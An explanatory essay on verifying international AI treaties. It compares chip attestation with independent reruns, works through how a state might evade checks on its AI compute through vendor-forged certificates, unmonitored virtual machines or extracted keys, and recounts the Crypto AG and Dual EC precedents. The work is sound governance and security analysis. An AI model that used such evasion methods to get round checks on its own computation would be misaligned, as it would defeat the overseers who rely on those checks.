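# Hardware attestation and independent reruns between states that distrust each other's chip makers

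## Two ways to check a rival's computation

AI verification means checking what someone else claims to have done with an AI system. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, includes claims about the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the amount of computing equipment in use. Verification is also useful to companies and regulators, but it is hardest between states. A government that holds back its AI development while a rival secretly carries on may end up weaker. States may therefore refuse to limit themselves unless they can check one another, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues. The paper borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose computation is in question, and the verifier is the party that wants evidence about it.

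A verifier can get evidence about a computation in two ways. It can accept a signed statement from the chip that did the work (attestation), or it can repeat the work on equipment it trusts (a rerun). Attestation depends on secret keys, and a few companies, most of them American, control the keys for the leading AI chips. A government that considers the United States a rival therefore has reason to hesitate before relying on attestation.

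### One declaration and the terms it needs

Suppose states A and B have agreed to run only AI models that have passed certain tests. A laboratory in A declares that on 3 March its data centre ran the approved model M on input x and produced output y. B suspects that the laboratory used a stronger, untested model instead. A is the prover and B the verifier. B has no reason to treat the laboratory and its government as separate parties. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes in the worst case that a government and all its domestic companies cheat together.

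The laboratory does most of its arithmetic on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Model M is a program together with a very long list of numbers, the weights, and anyone who copies both has the model. In training, the computer starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step, using a body of data, until the model does its task better. Inference uses the finished weights to turn an input into an output, as when a chatbot answers a question. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report on security hardware for AI chips, treats both training and inference as procedures that take in some data and put out different data. This helps a verifier, because "M on x gave y" and "this dataset gave these weights" then have the same form, f(x) = y.

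A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash. A therefore commits to M, x and y on 3 March by giving B their hashes. B learns almost nothing about the model, but A cannot later swap in a different one, because its hash would not match. If an input is short enough that B might guess it, A adds a random number before hashing.

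A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature fits its message and was made with the private key. This check does not show whether the signer was the rightful owner or a thief with a copy of the key. The person checking also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate addresses this with a statement, signed by a third party, that the key belongs to a given person or device, so anyone who relies on the certificate has to trust that third party.

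### A signed report, or a second run

In attestation, the third party is the chip maker. It puts a secret key into each GPU and certifies the matching public key. The GPU can then sign a report that lists its identity and hashes of the firmware and software it has loaded. B checks the signature, follows the certificate back to the chip maker, and compares the hashes with those of versions it accepts.

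So far B knows only what the chip had loaded. To show that M on x gave y, the loaded software must hash the model, the input and the output and put the hashes in a signed record. Baker and colleagues call such a record a workload certificate, and they note that a limited version already exists as open-source software. To rely on the certificate, B must believe that the key exists only inside a genuine chip, that the vendor certifies only genuine chips, that the firmware does what its published description says, and that the recording software cannot be made to record false information. If all four are true, B can check the claim without any AI chips of its own, because an ordinary computer can check a signature in a moment.

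A rerun starts from the commitments instead. B picks the declaration of 3 March from the many A has filed. A must then produce M, x and the settings of the run, and feed them to a machine that B trusts. The machine hashes what it receives and compares the hashes with those of 3 March, so A cannot substitute a different model, input or settings. Then it runs M on x and checks whether the output is y. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, describes this as checking a claim f(x) = y on the verifier's own hardware. Different GPUs round numbers differently, so an exact match requires extra records of how the original run was set up.

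A match shows that M turns x into y, and the date of the commitment shows that A had y by 3 March. The match does not show which machines did the work, or what else they did that day. Because nobody wants to repeat months of training, the verifier would rerun only randomly chosen segments of a training run. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might fabricate a training record whose segments pass this test even though the full run never took place, and they call for additional tests against such forgeries.

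### Accuracy, completeness and confidentiality

B may want three different things, and the two methods do not cover them equally.

Accuracy means that the declared work produced the declared result. Both methods address it. An accurate declaration can still describe a breach. If the laboratory declares that it ran a model that failed its tests, every check will pass. Baker and colleagues therefore treat compliance as a separate step, after the verifier has established what ran.

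Completeness means that nothing undeclared ran. Suppose the laboratory ran M on x as declared but also ran the forbidden model overnight on the same machines, without declaring it. Rerunning every declared item would reveal nothing wrong, so reruns alone give no evidence of completeness. Attestation could in principle do better. Baker and colleagues sketch a scheme based on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. If that software issues a workload certificate for every job, and A can't switch off the software or delete its records, then a gap in the records becomes visible. They say the design still needs research, and it would cover only chips that have secure boot and that B knows about.

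A verifier that prefers reruns needs other instruments to deal with undeclared work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that hash everything passing in and out of a data centre, so that A must later explain the traffic by declared work. A could still run hidden work, but would have trouble getting the results out. Power meters seem simpler, since computation uses electricity, but they can leave room for a lot of hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading fails to exclude, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. On Nvidia's A100 GPUs the worst-case figure was 1.16, more than the entire declared capacity, and a schedule they designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41.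 The figure fell to 0.059 under their most restrictive assumptions, which include a verifier that can rerun the declared work under observed operating conditions. Reruns can therefore help check that A has declared all its work, by showing how much power the declared work should have used, but only when combined with a separate measurement of the power actually used.

These checks cannot find a data centre that A never declared. In the forum discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a commenter objected that any such scheme first needs trustworthy tracking of chips. The person who replied agreed but said that tracking was out of scope. The gap is serious because a cheater will target the weakest check. Baker and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it with the check that is easiest to evade.

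Confidentiality means that A's secrets stay secret while B checks, though B may also want to hide the questions in its tests. Attestation has an advantage over a rerun here because the signed record can consist of hashes and M never leaves A's building. Confidential computing, a related hardware feature, goes further by isolating and encrypting a workload so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran code that all sides had inspected on data that each side kept private. He thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not bet on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

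A rerun, on the other hand, raises a confidentiality problem because the checking machine needs the weights of M, which A is very reluctant to give to a rival. The rerun therefore needs a facility that B trusts to compute correctly and A trusts to leak nothing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a mutually trusted data centre and call the required infrastructure "a tall order".

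### The covert adversary

Neither method comes close to guaranteeing that A can never cheat, even once. Writers on AI treaties mostly hold B's check to a milder standard, which Aumann and Lindell (2010) developed for cryptography in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cryptographers had usually assumed either opponents who follow the rules but snoop, or opponents who will do anything at all. Protection against the first kind takes little computation but is weak, while protection against the second is strong but often too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell defined a covert adversary between the two, who is willing to break any rule but does not want to be caught. Their definition requires that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor. A cheat can still succeed and keep the gains.

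Aumann and Lindell had diplomacy in mind as one setting for their model, and it suits treaties well. A state gains from secretly breaking an agreement because the others keep to it, and they will stop once they find out. A state that does not care about discovery could stay out of the agreement or leave it. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies the model to rules on AI training. It cites as a precedent the START treaties on nuclear arms, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

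The deterrence condition in Cankaya's working paper is a simple inequality. Cheating does not pay if

q × C > G,

where q is the probability of detection, C is what A loses if B catches it, and G is what A expects to gain. B can raise q by sampling. If a fraction p of A's records is false and B checks k of them at random, B finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks, which catch misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% probability, and the total number of records makes no difference. This is what makes reruns affordable, as B repeats a few thousand computations out of perhaps many billions.

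Sampling works poorly when false records are rare. If only one record in a million is false, the same formula gives those 3,200 checks about a 0.3% chance of finding it. B's sampling could catch a long secret training run that takes a great many false records to hide. It would probably miss someone asking a model one forbidden question, unless B has another way to choose which records to check.

Cankaya's working paper raises two further complications. First, B can't tell from a mismatch alone whether A cheated or the hardware malfunctioned, since a stray particle from space can flip a bit in memory. A has less to fear from cheating if it knows B will accept malfunction as an excuse, but B will wreck the agreement if it treats every glitch as cheating. Second, A can build a copy of the verification system at home and test ways of cheating on it for as long as it likes before trying one on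 the real system.

### If the rival's government can direct the chip maker

The discussion of attestation so far has assumed an honest vendor. How far can B trust each kind of evidence if it believes that A's government can give the vendor orders?

Suppose that, for the declaration of 3 March, A's government has the vendor certify a key that sits in an ordinary computer rather than in a GPU. That computer can now sign a report that M turned x into y, whatever really ran. B will find that both the signature and the vendor's certificate are valid. For this check, q in the inequality has dropped to almost zero, and no penalty C, however large, will deter A. Even without proof that a vendor has ever done this, B cannot rely on the check, because B could not tell if one had. The working paper finds it unlikely that states will trust commercial vendors to hold out against foreign governments, "let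 alone their own governments".

The forged key does not help A against a rerun, because B's machine computes y itself and ignores the signature. But if B's machine contains GPUs from the same vendor as A's, a hidden change to the design might make both machines produce the same wrong answer. Comparing the answers would not reveal this shared fault. B needs an independent rerun, on equipment that it has chosen and trusts and that A does not control, which a state without an advanced chip industry may find hard to arrange. The network devices and meters that B wants for completeness also contain chips, so it matters who made those too.

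The problem also depends on which state the chip vendor belongs to. If A runs its data centre on GPUs from B's country, B may be comfortable with attestation, but A has to wonder whether the chips leak its secrets. An agreement that binds both states has to work in both directions. Baker and colleagues name verification between the United States and China as the case where untrusted suppliers matter most, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that rivals would have to audit hardware and software jointly before either could be confident that no backdoors exist. Experts disagree widely on whether verification hardware for use between states is feasible. The Board reports estimates ranging from "total impossibility" to two years and tens of millions of dollars before large-scale production could start.

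## Nvidia's GPU attestation and who could forge it

Nvidia builds attestation into two generations of data-centre GPUs, Hopper (including the H100 and H200) and Blackwell (including the B200 and B300). It designed the system for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider and don't want the provider to read their data or swap their program for another. These companies can treat the chip maker as a neutral third party. When B uses the system to check A, the chip maker may be one of A's own companies, so B has more people to worry about at each step, though the checks are the same.

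Nvidia publishes only an outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) filled in much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between an H100 and the software that controls it, and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the procedure for a single chip is identical on Blackwell and Hopper.

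### From the fused secret to the accepted report

The chain starts at the factory, where Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses inside each GPU. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host computer can't read it. B has to trust that nobody kept a copy during manufacture. It can't test this, because a copied key makes the same signatures as the original.

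Nvidia then vouches for the key with a chain of certificates (Gu and colleagues counted five). The first is Nvidia's root certificate, which Nvidia signs with its own key, so B has to accept it on trust. The next two are for the chip model and the "provisioner", the Nvidia authority that certifies individual chips. The provisioner's key signs the fourth, which is for the particular GPU. The GPU's own fused key signs the fifth, which covers the key that will later sign reports. The checking software uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, so A can't substitute a different one. B is still exposed to Nvidia, because the chain is only trustworthy if everyone who can use Nvidia's certifying keys is honest and Nvidia keeps those keys from being stolen.

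When the GPU starts, it loads its firmware in stages, checking that Nvidia signed each stage (secure boot) and hashing what it loads (measured boot). The chip then combines the fused secret with some of these hashes to compute the key that signs reports, which ties each report to the firmware as well as the chip. Nvidia introduced measured boot and the on-chip root of trust with Hopper, so older chips such as the A100 lack them.

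Measured boot shows B which firmware version the chip loaded, but not whether that version contains a backdoor. Most of the relevant code is closed, so B has to rely on the honesty of Nvidia's programmers. Outsiders can find out little for themselves, as Gu and colleagues showed when they tested the firewall that is supposed to hide the GPU's control registers from the machine's owner in confidential mode. They read all 4.2 million positions and found 1,042 that still returned a value. No public document explains what all of those registers do, and the researchers asked Nvidia to explain why they have to stay exposed.

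B now sends a fresh random number, a nonce, and the GPU has to include it in the report. Without a nonce, A could record one good report in January and replay it for the rest of the year. B can generate the number itself, so this step requires no further trust in the vendor. A correct nonce proves only that someone with the signing key made the report after B sent the number, not that the GPU that signed it is the one doing the work. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, listed this among the unsolved problems in a conference talk in June. They said that in a system with many parts, one device can answer in place of another unless something binds the parts together.

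The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting. It also identifies the driver (the program through which the computer controls the GPU) and the firmware version. The report describes the state of the GPU but not the model or the program that runs it, so B has to learn about those from the CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the server.

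To check a hash, B needs to know the correct value, so Nvidia publishes signed lists of correct values, called "golden" measurements, for each version of its firmware and drivers. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes two ways to make the comparison. B can send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed verdict, or run the comparison on its own computer. If B runs the comparison itself, it doesn't have to trust Nvidia's verdict, but it must still trust the published values, because nobody outside Nvidia can compile the closed firmware and work out its hash.

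The software must also check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, for example because a key leaked. It queries an Nvidia server which, according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, gives the status of device certificates in real time. Nvidia must revoke the keys it knows to be compromised and leave the good ones valid. A false revocation would make an honest laboratory look like a cheat, so A has reason to worry about this step if the vendor answers to B's government.

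Finally, Nvidia's confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell depends on the CPU's own trusted execution environment, which must be Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Either one creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the owner's software can't read it. The CPU hashes the software that it loads into the virtual machine and signs its own report with a key that Intel or AMD has certified. The driver inside the virtual machine agrees on a shared key with the GPU, and the two encrypt the data that passes between them. Nvidia's service can check both reports together.

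So B has to trust Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia, and all three are American companies. Intel also runs a checking service, but it examines only the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's returns no result at all. If a treaty relied on these services, the vendors, and any government that can command them, could stop verification whenever they liked.

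### What an honest report leaves out

Suppose for now that all the vendors are honest. For the declaration of 3 March, the virtual machine would need a program that hashes M, x and y and records the hashes. B can check the program if its source code is public and always compiles to the same file. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) rely on this for every layer of software above the CPU's closed firmware. Anyone can rebuild the software from source and compare its hash with the one in the report, so a substitution is exposed if even one honest person does this and finds a mismatch.

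The measurement also has to cover everything that can affect the result. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers gaps in this coverage perhaps the most likely way for such a scheme to fail, since a cheat who finds one doesn't need to break any cryptography. For example, A might pass the program a setting at launch, outside the hashed files, that switches off the recording or loads another model. She cites a security firm's audit of a WhatsApp design where incomplete measurement was a major source of weaknesses. Attestation usually happens only once, at startup, as Nvidia notes, so B also needs assurance that nobody could alter the software in the virtual machine afterwards.

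A report about one virtual machine also doesn't rule out a second one. Gloria Z objects that the owner could start another virtual machine on the same hardware with no monitoring in it, and neither would contain any trace of the other. She calculates that if A used 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, it could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days. That would reach the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The secure-boot scheme that Baker and colleagues sketched is meant to address this gap by recording every job on a chip.

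### One GPU or many

Large models need many GPUs at once, and attestation is no longer limited to one GPU, though the research literature can suggest that it is. In a paper presented at a 2026 conference, Gu and colleagues tested a single H100 because their server did not support confidential computing on several GPUs together.

Hopper was first to get a multi-GPU mode, called "Protected PCIe", in which one confidential virtual machine takes over all eight GPUs of a server and the four switches that connect them. Nvidia extended attestation to the switches. Data sent over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, stays unencrypted in this mode, but Blackwell encrypts it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) described confidential virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, although the software was not quite ready. Release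 notes from the same month (Nvidia, 2025) list the B200 for single-GPU use only. A user in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that eight B200s were working together with a newer driver, and Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential container platform now list the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

The best independent evidence that this works in practice is *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), though Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology. They ran the same jobs on eight B200s with confidential mode on and off, changing nothing else. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its speed and training lost 10–13%, almost all of it to encrypting the traffic between GPUs. With standard software settings,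 the loss could reach 30–40%. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance for inference, but its own measurements on the B300 show losses between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the load. These losses are modest for a state that wants an agreement to work. Neither set of figures measures security, and Asad and Grunseid state that they took the protection as given and measured only the slowdown.

Size rules out fewer models for a single TEE than it used to. Asad and Grunseid's tests from June 2026 include a model with 397 billion weights on a server with eight B200s, which has about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, or 183 gigabytes per chip. Gloria Z wrote the same month that the leading models are too large for a single TEE. A large training run, however, spreads over thousands of GPUs in many servers, and Asad and Grunseid measured nothing that crosses between servers. With Hopper and Blackwell,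 B would get a separate report for each server and would have to establish by other means that all the servers belong to the declared run.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is meant to extend the protected area to a whole rack of GPUs, which Nvidia describes as the first trusted execution environment at that scale. Nertney and Gilson also discussed this system in their talk, and said one challenge was attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single unit.

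### A valid report without a chip

If A's government has the vendor certify a key in an ordinary computer, that computer can forge a report that passes every step of this chain. The provisioner's key is enough to issue the certificate. The computer can then certify a second key for signing reports, as a real GPU would. It can fill in the 64 records with the correct hashes, which are public, and include B's nonce. The revocation check also passes, because Nvidia's server lists the certificate as in good standing.

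This works because B checks statements backed by the certifying key, not the chip itself, so whoever holds that key can certify anything as a genuine chip. For the same reason, Gloria Z describes the origin of the keys as the hardest part of the technology to accept.

To make a false claim about the model, A also needs a false CPU report, because the CPU's report covers the software in the virtual machine. The holder of Intel's or AMD's certifying key can forge one in the same way. Relying on two vendors often makes forgery easier, because A may need to forge only one of the reports. If A owns a genuine Nvidia GPU, it can combine a genuine GPU report with a forged CPU report that lists the approved software. This would deceive B even if Nvidia were honest. B is only as safe as the less trustworthy vendor, and having two adds no independence if both answer to the same government.

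A vendor could also put a backdoor in the official firmware so that real chips give false reports. This would be riskier for the vendor than forging a certificate, because the firmware would go out to every customer and some of them might find the backdoor. The vendor could use a forged certificate on a single occasion without changing the public firmware.

Trask and colleagues, whose team includes Google and OpenMined, state this assumption openly. They write that an enclave (another word for a TEE) protects its users unless the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip work together against them. They add that the root of trust is broken if the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys.

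Their own experiment shows where the assumption is reasonable. An outside group wanted to test one of Google's models with secret questions, and Google did not want to hand over the model. The model and the questions both went into an H100 enclave on Google's cloud, so Google ran the computer that tested its own model. To cheat, it would have needed help from a chip maker. It is hard to see why Nvidia, Intel or AMD would risk its reputation with every other customer to improve the score of one Google model. The experiment was an advance on an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which had used only an old, small model and five rows of test data. But nobody in either case had to consider what a chip maker would do if its own government ordered it to help cheat.

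### Vendor, prover and verifier

How much B can learn from a valid report therefore depends on where the vendor is. The table is for machines with Nvidia GPUs and Intel or AMD processors, and it leaves out for now what A could do with physical access to them.

| Case | Example | What a valid report tells the verifier | What the prover has to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and prover in the same state | China checks an American laboratory | Little. The American government might be able to order a forged report | Little from the vendor |
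| Vendor in the verifier's state | The United States checks a Chinese laboratory | A lot. The vendor has no motive to help the laboratory cheat | Hidden access to its secrets, or a false revocation that makes it look guilty |
| Vendor in a third state | Two states check each other, and neither is the United States | It depends on how close the vendor's state is to the prover | The same dangers if the vendor's state is close to the verifier |

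An agreement between the United States and China would involve both of the first two cases. China would get weak evidence about American laboratories, while the United States would get strong evidence about Chinese laboratories that use American chips. Those Chinese laboratories would also have to accept the risk in the last column, and China has already raised questions of this kind about Nvidia's H20 chip. The third case looks better in principle, but the vendor's state would have to be neutral towards both sides and strong enough to resist pressure from either. Gloria Z thinks a treaty that relies only on vendors headquartered in one country is probably unacceptable. Some proposals would share the root of trust among several parties or move it away from the vendor.

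A small calculation shows how much collusion matters. The numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them. Suppose that before seeing any report, B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is violating the agreement. Let c be the chance that a violator can still show a valid report, by whatever means, and assume that an honest A can always show one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a violation once B has seen a valid report is

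0.2 × c / (0.2 × c + 0.8).

If B puts the chance that A can get reports forged, c, at 0.01, the report lowers B's suspicion from 20% to about 0.25%. If c is 0.5, suspicion falls only to about 11%, and if c is 1, it stays at 20%. The quality of the cryptography matters little here, because a stronger signature scheme doesn't lower c if A's easiest way to forge a report is to ask the vendor to sign it.

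More reports don't help either, because whether A can use the vendor's key is a single fact. If A can forge one report, it can forge any number of them, so B's suspicion would stay at about 11% however many valid reports it collected. If each report were instead a separate gamble with c = 0.5, ten valid ones in a row would lower B's suspicion to about 0.02%. Random spot checks in a rerun differ because each additional check gives B another chance to catch a false record.

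A larger penalty cannot make up for a c of 0.5 either, because A knows whether it has access to the key. If it does, it can expect the forged report to pass.

### When the prover owns the machine

If A can extract a signing key from a genuine chip, it can forge reports without the vendor's help. A has the machines in its own building, with engineers, laboratories and as much time as it likes, so c may be larger than it looked in the second row of the table, where the vendor belongs to B's state.

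Nvidia's stated goals cover part of this danger. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks", including devices that tap the connections to the GPU or the computer's memory, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues explain that opening up the GPU is hard because its memory is inside the same package as the processor, and anyone who tries to get at it is likely to destroy the chip. The CPU's memory, by contrast, normally sits in separate modules on the circuit board.

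In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, a physical attack on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). They extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. The attack also affected Nvidia's attestation. Without taking a key from a GPU, the researchers could use the stolen CPU keys to make a workload appear to be running under Nvidia's confidential computing when it was not. B's dependence on the weaker of two vendors is therefore a practical problem even if both vendors are honest.

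Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, described two other physical attacks that month, both on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Like TEE.fail, they defeated both attestation and confidentiality, and their equipment cost between $50 and $1,000.

Intel and AMD both published advisories in response to TEE.fail, according to SecurityWeek. Intel says physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, meaning that it never promised to prevent them. This is consistent with how the industry has always described the technology. It may be acceptable to a cloud customer, because a cloud provider can keep its servers in locked cages, film its staff and dismiss anyone who tampers with the machines. But a treaty must work even when the machines' owner wants the tampering to succeed. Gloria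 Z considers extracting keys one of the easier options for a state in that position.

Some work from 2026 still overstates the protection. Asad and Grunseid list people with physical access among those who could otherwise read a customer's data, and write that confidential computing "closes this gap". Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could physically inspect the memory and still not recover the data. Both claims are hard to reconcile with TEE.fail, at least if the attacker has some skill and is free to modify the server.

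The earlier calculation can take this into account. Let v be the chance that A gets help from a vendor and e the chance that it extracts a key unnoticed. If the two are independent, then c = 1 − (1 − v)(1 − e). Suppose the vendor is in B's own state, so v is only 0.01, but B puts e at 0.3. Then c is about 0.31, and a valid report reduces B's suspicion from 20% to about 7%, instead of to 0.25%. These numbers are again only illustrative, and 0.3 may well be too low given unrestricted access and equipment this cheap.

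Revocation offers limited help, because a vendor has to know that a key has been stolen before it can revoke it, and a state that extracts a key for its own use has good reason to hide the theft. B would do better to make attempts to extract keys visible. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that no hardware will withstand a determined state indefinitely, so treaty hardware should be designed to be tamper-evident, meaning that inspectors can see afterwards whether someone has interfered with it. Seals, cameras and inspections around the servers could lower e, but they would also remove one of the main attractions of attestation, that B could check A's work without sending anyone into the building.

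Nvidia's rack-scale system, Vera Rubin, will change who B has to trust, because Nvidia supplies the CPU as well as the GPUs. Stolen Intel or AMD keys should then be of no use to A. But Nvidia would presumably vouch for both the CPU and GPU reports, and control of one certifying authority would be enough to forge everything B sees.

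## Crypto AG and Dual EC: governments that tampered through a supplier

Much of the case against relying on attestation depends on v, the chance that a vendor helps a government forge a report. Nobody can measure v, but there are two precedents for governments turning a trusted supplier against its customers. American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote Dual EC, a public standard whose design allowed a back door, and very probably held the key to it.

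### Machines that worked

Crypto AG, based near Zug in Switzerland, sold machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. In June 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought the company in equal shares for 25 million Swiss francs. They hid their ownership by using a Liechtenstein law firm and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. The CIA bought out the Germans in 1994 and kept the company until it sold its product lines in 2018. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* traces American influence back further, to an unwritten agreement with the founder, Boris Hagelin, in the early 1950s.

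An electronic cipher machine turns a secret key into a stream of bits that look random and mixes them with the message. A receiver with the same key produces the same stream and removes it to recover the message. From 1965, the NSA designed circuits for Crypto AG whose streams looked random but had a weakness that let the NSA read the messages if it used enough computing power. One voice encryptor hid its key in the opening signal, but the other machines didn't send out any secrets.

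According to Daily Sabah (2020), some 120 countries bought from Crypto AG, including Iran, India and Pakistan, though not the Soviet Union or China. A few favoured countries got secure machines, but the NSA kept removing countries from this group, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, even though they were American allies.

Customers who tested their Crypto AG machines could find a real fault, insist on a repair, and confirm that it stopped the attack they knew about, yet their messages could still be read. By 1976 the Italians and Egyptians had found the weakness in one model and demanded an explanation. Crypto AG fitted a new algorithm, different for each customer, but the NSA could still read the messages with more computing. In 1979 the Argentine navy found a flaw in a newer model and also accepted a replacement, which came from the NSA. A version released in 1981 could withstand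 an advanced form of the standard test in which the attacker already has some of the original text, but Crypto Museum describes it as just as exploitable as before.

Most of the company's engineers didn't know who owned it, and some made the machines too secure. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, gave the Syrian army a sound algorithm in place of a rigged one, and the NSA lost access to its traffic. Crypto AG fired him in 1977. (Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation and left by choice.)

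Suspicion became public in the 1990s. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992, and after his release he accused the company of rigging its machines. The Swiss federal police examined some of them and found no evidence of rigging. In 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* reported the minutes of a 1975 meeting that placed an NSA cryptographer among the company's advisers. Crypto AG's chief executive dismissed the allegations as "pure invention".

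Proof came in February 2020, when American, German and Swiss journalists published findings from a leaked 96-page CIA history and an oral history by BND officers, which the National Security Archive describes. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, remarked that the rigging was already known and only the documents were new. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry then independently confirmed the central claim. SecurityWeek reported that the inquiry found Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. The secret ownership is therefore well established. Claims about how much the agencies could read, such as 96% of intercepted messages from the electronic machines around 1980, come from their own histories and are harder to check.

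### Dual EC and its two constants

Computers need random numbers for encryption. Some serve as keys and must stay secret, while others, such as nonces, are sent unencrypted. A pseudorandom number generator starts with a small amount of real randomness, its internal state, and computes from it as many numbers as the computer needs. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later number, so the outputs must not reveal it.

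In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included a generator called Dual EC DRBG. It uses an elliptic curve, which here means a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives sP. Computing sP is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP.

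The standard fixes two points, P and Q. Write x(R) for the x-coordinate of a point R. If the current state is s₁, the generator puts out

r₁ = x(s₁Q)

and moves to the next state,

s₂ = x(s₁P).

Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ, and sees the output r₁. They use the equation of the curve to find the point R = s₁Q that has r₁ as its x-coordinate. Then they multiply it by d:

dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.

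The x-coordinate of this point is s₂, the next state, which lets the attacker run the public algorithm and predict the generator's later output. The equation allows two values for the y-coordinate, but both lead to the same s₂. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, candidates, which takes little time.

A suitable d always exists for points on this curve, but it is an open question whether anyone knows it. Calculating d from P and Q is as hard as recovering s from sP. But whoever creates Q can first choose a secret number k, publish Q = kP, and then easily calculate d from k.

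### From the 2007 warning to the Juniper attack

Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson presented this attack at a conference in August 2007. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they pointed out that the standard did not explain where Q came from. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised against using the generator under any circumstances. NIST kept the generator in the standard and wrote to Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'".

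*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an October 2004 email exchange in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, answered that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. He wrote that it could have been generated openly, but that the NSA "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it in public. Users could choose their own points, but a product needed the official ones to get government certification.

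In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of RSA's software libraries. RSA's chief, Art Coviello, said the default had let the company meet government requirements, according to SecurityWeek (2014). NIST (2013) had by then advised everyone to stop using the generator. It dropped Dual EC from a draft revision in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence, and finalized the revised standard in June 2015.

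Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others showed that the attack works on real products. They replaced the constants in several software libraries with a pair whose d they knew, then used a cluster of 16 processors to attack encrypted web connections. Breaking one version of RSA's library took less than three seconds, and the harder of two attacks on Microsoft's took about three hours. Bernstein and colleagues add that predicting a single random number can also expose a server's secret signing key, if the server uses a common type of signature. The attacker can then impersonate the server. An attacker can therefore also use a back door built for eavesdropping to forge signatures, which is the threat that matters for attestation.

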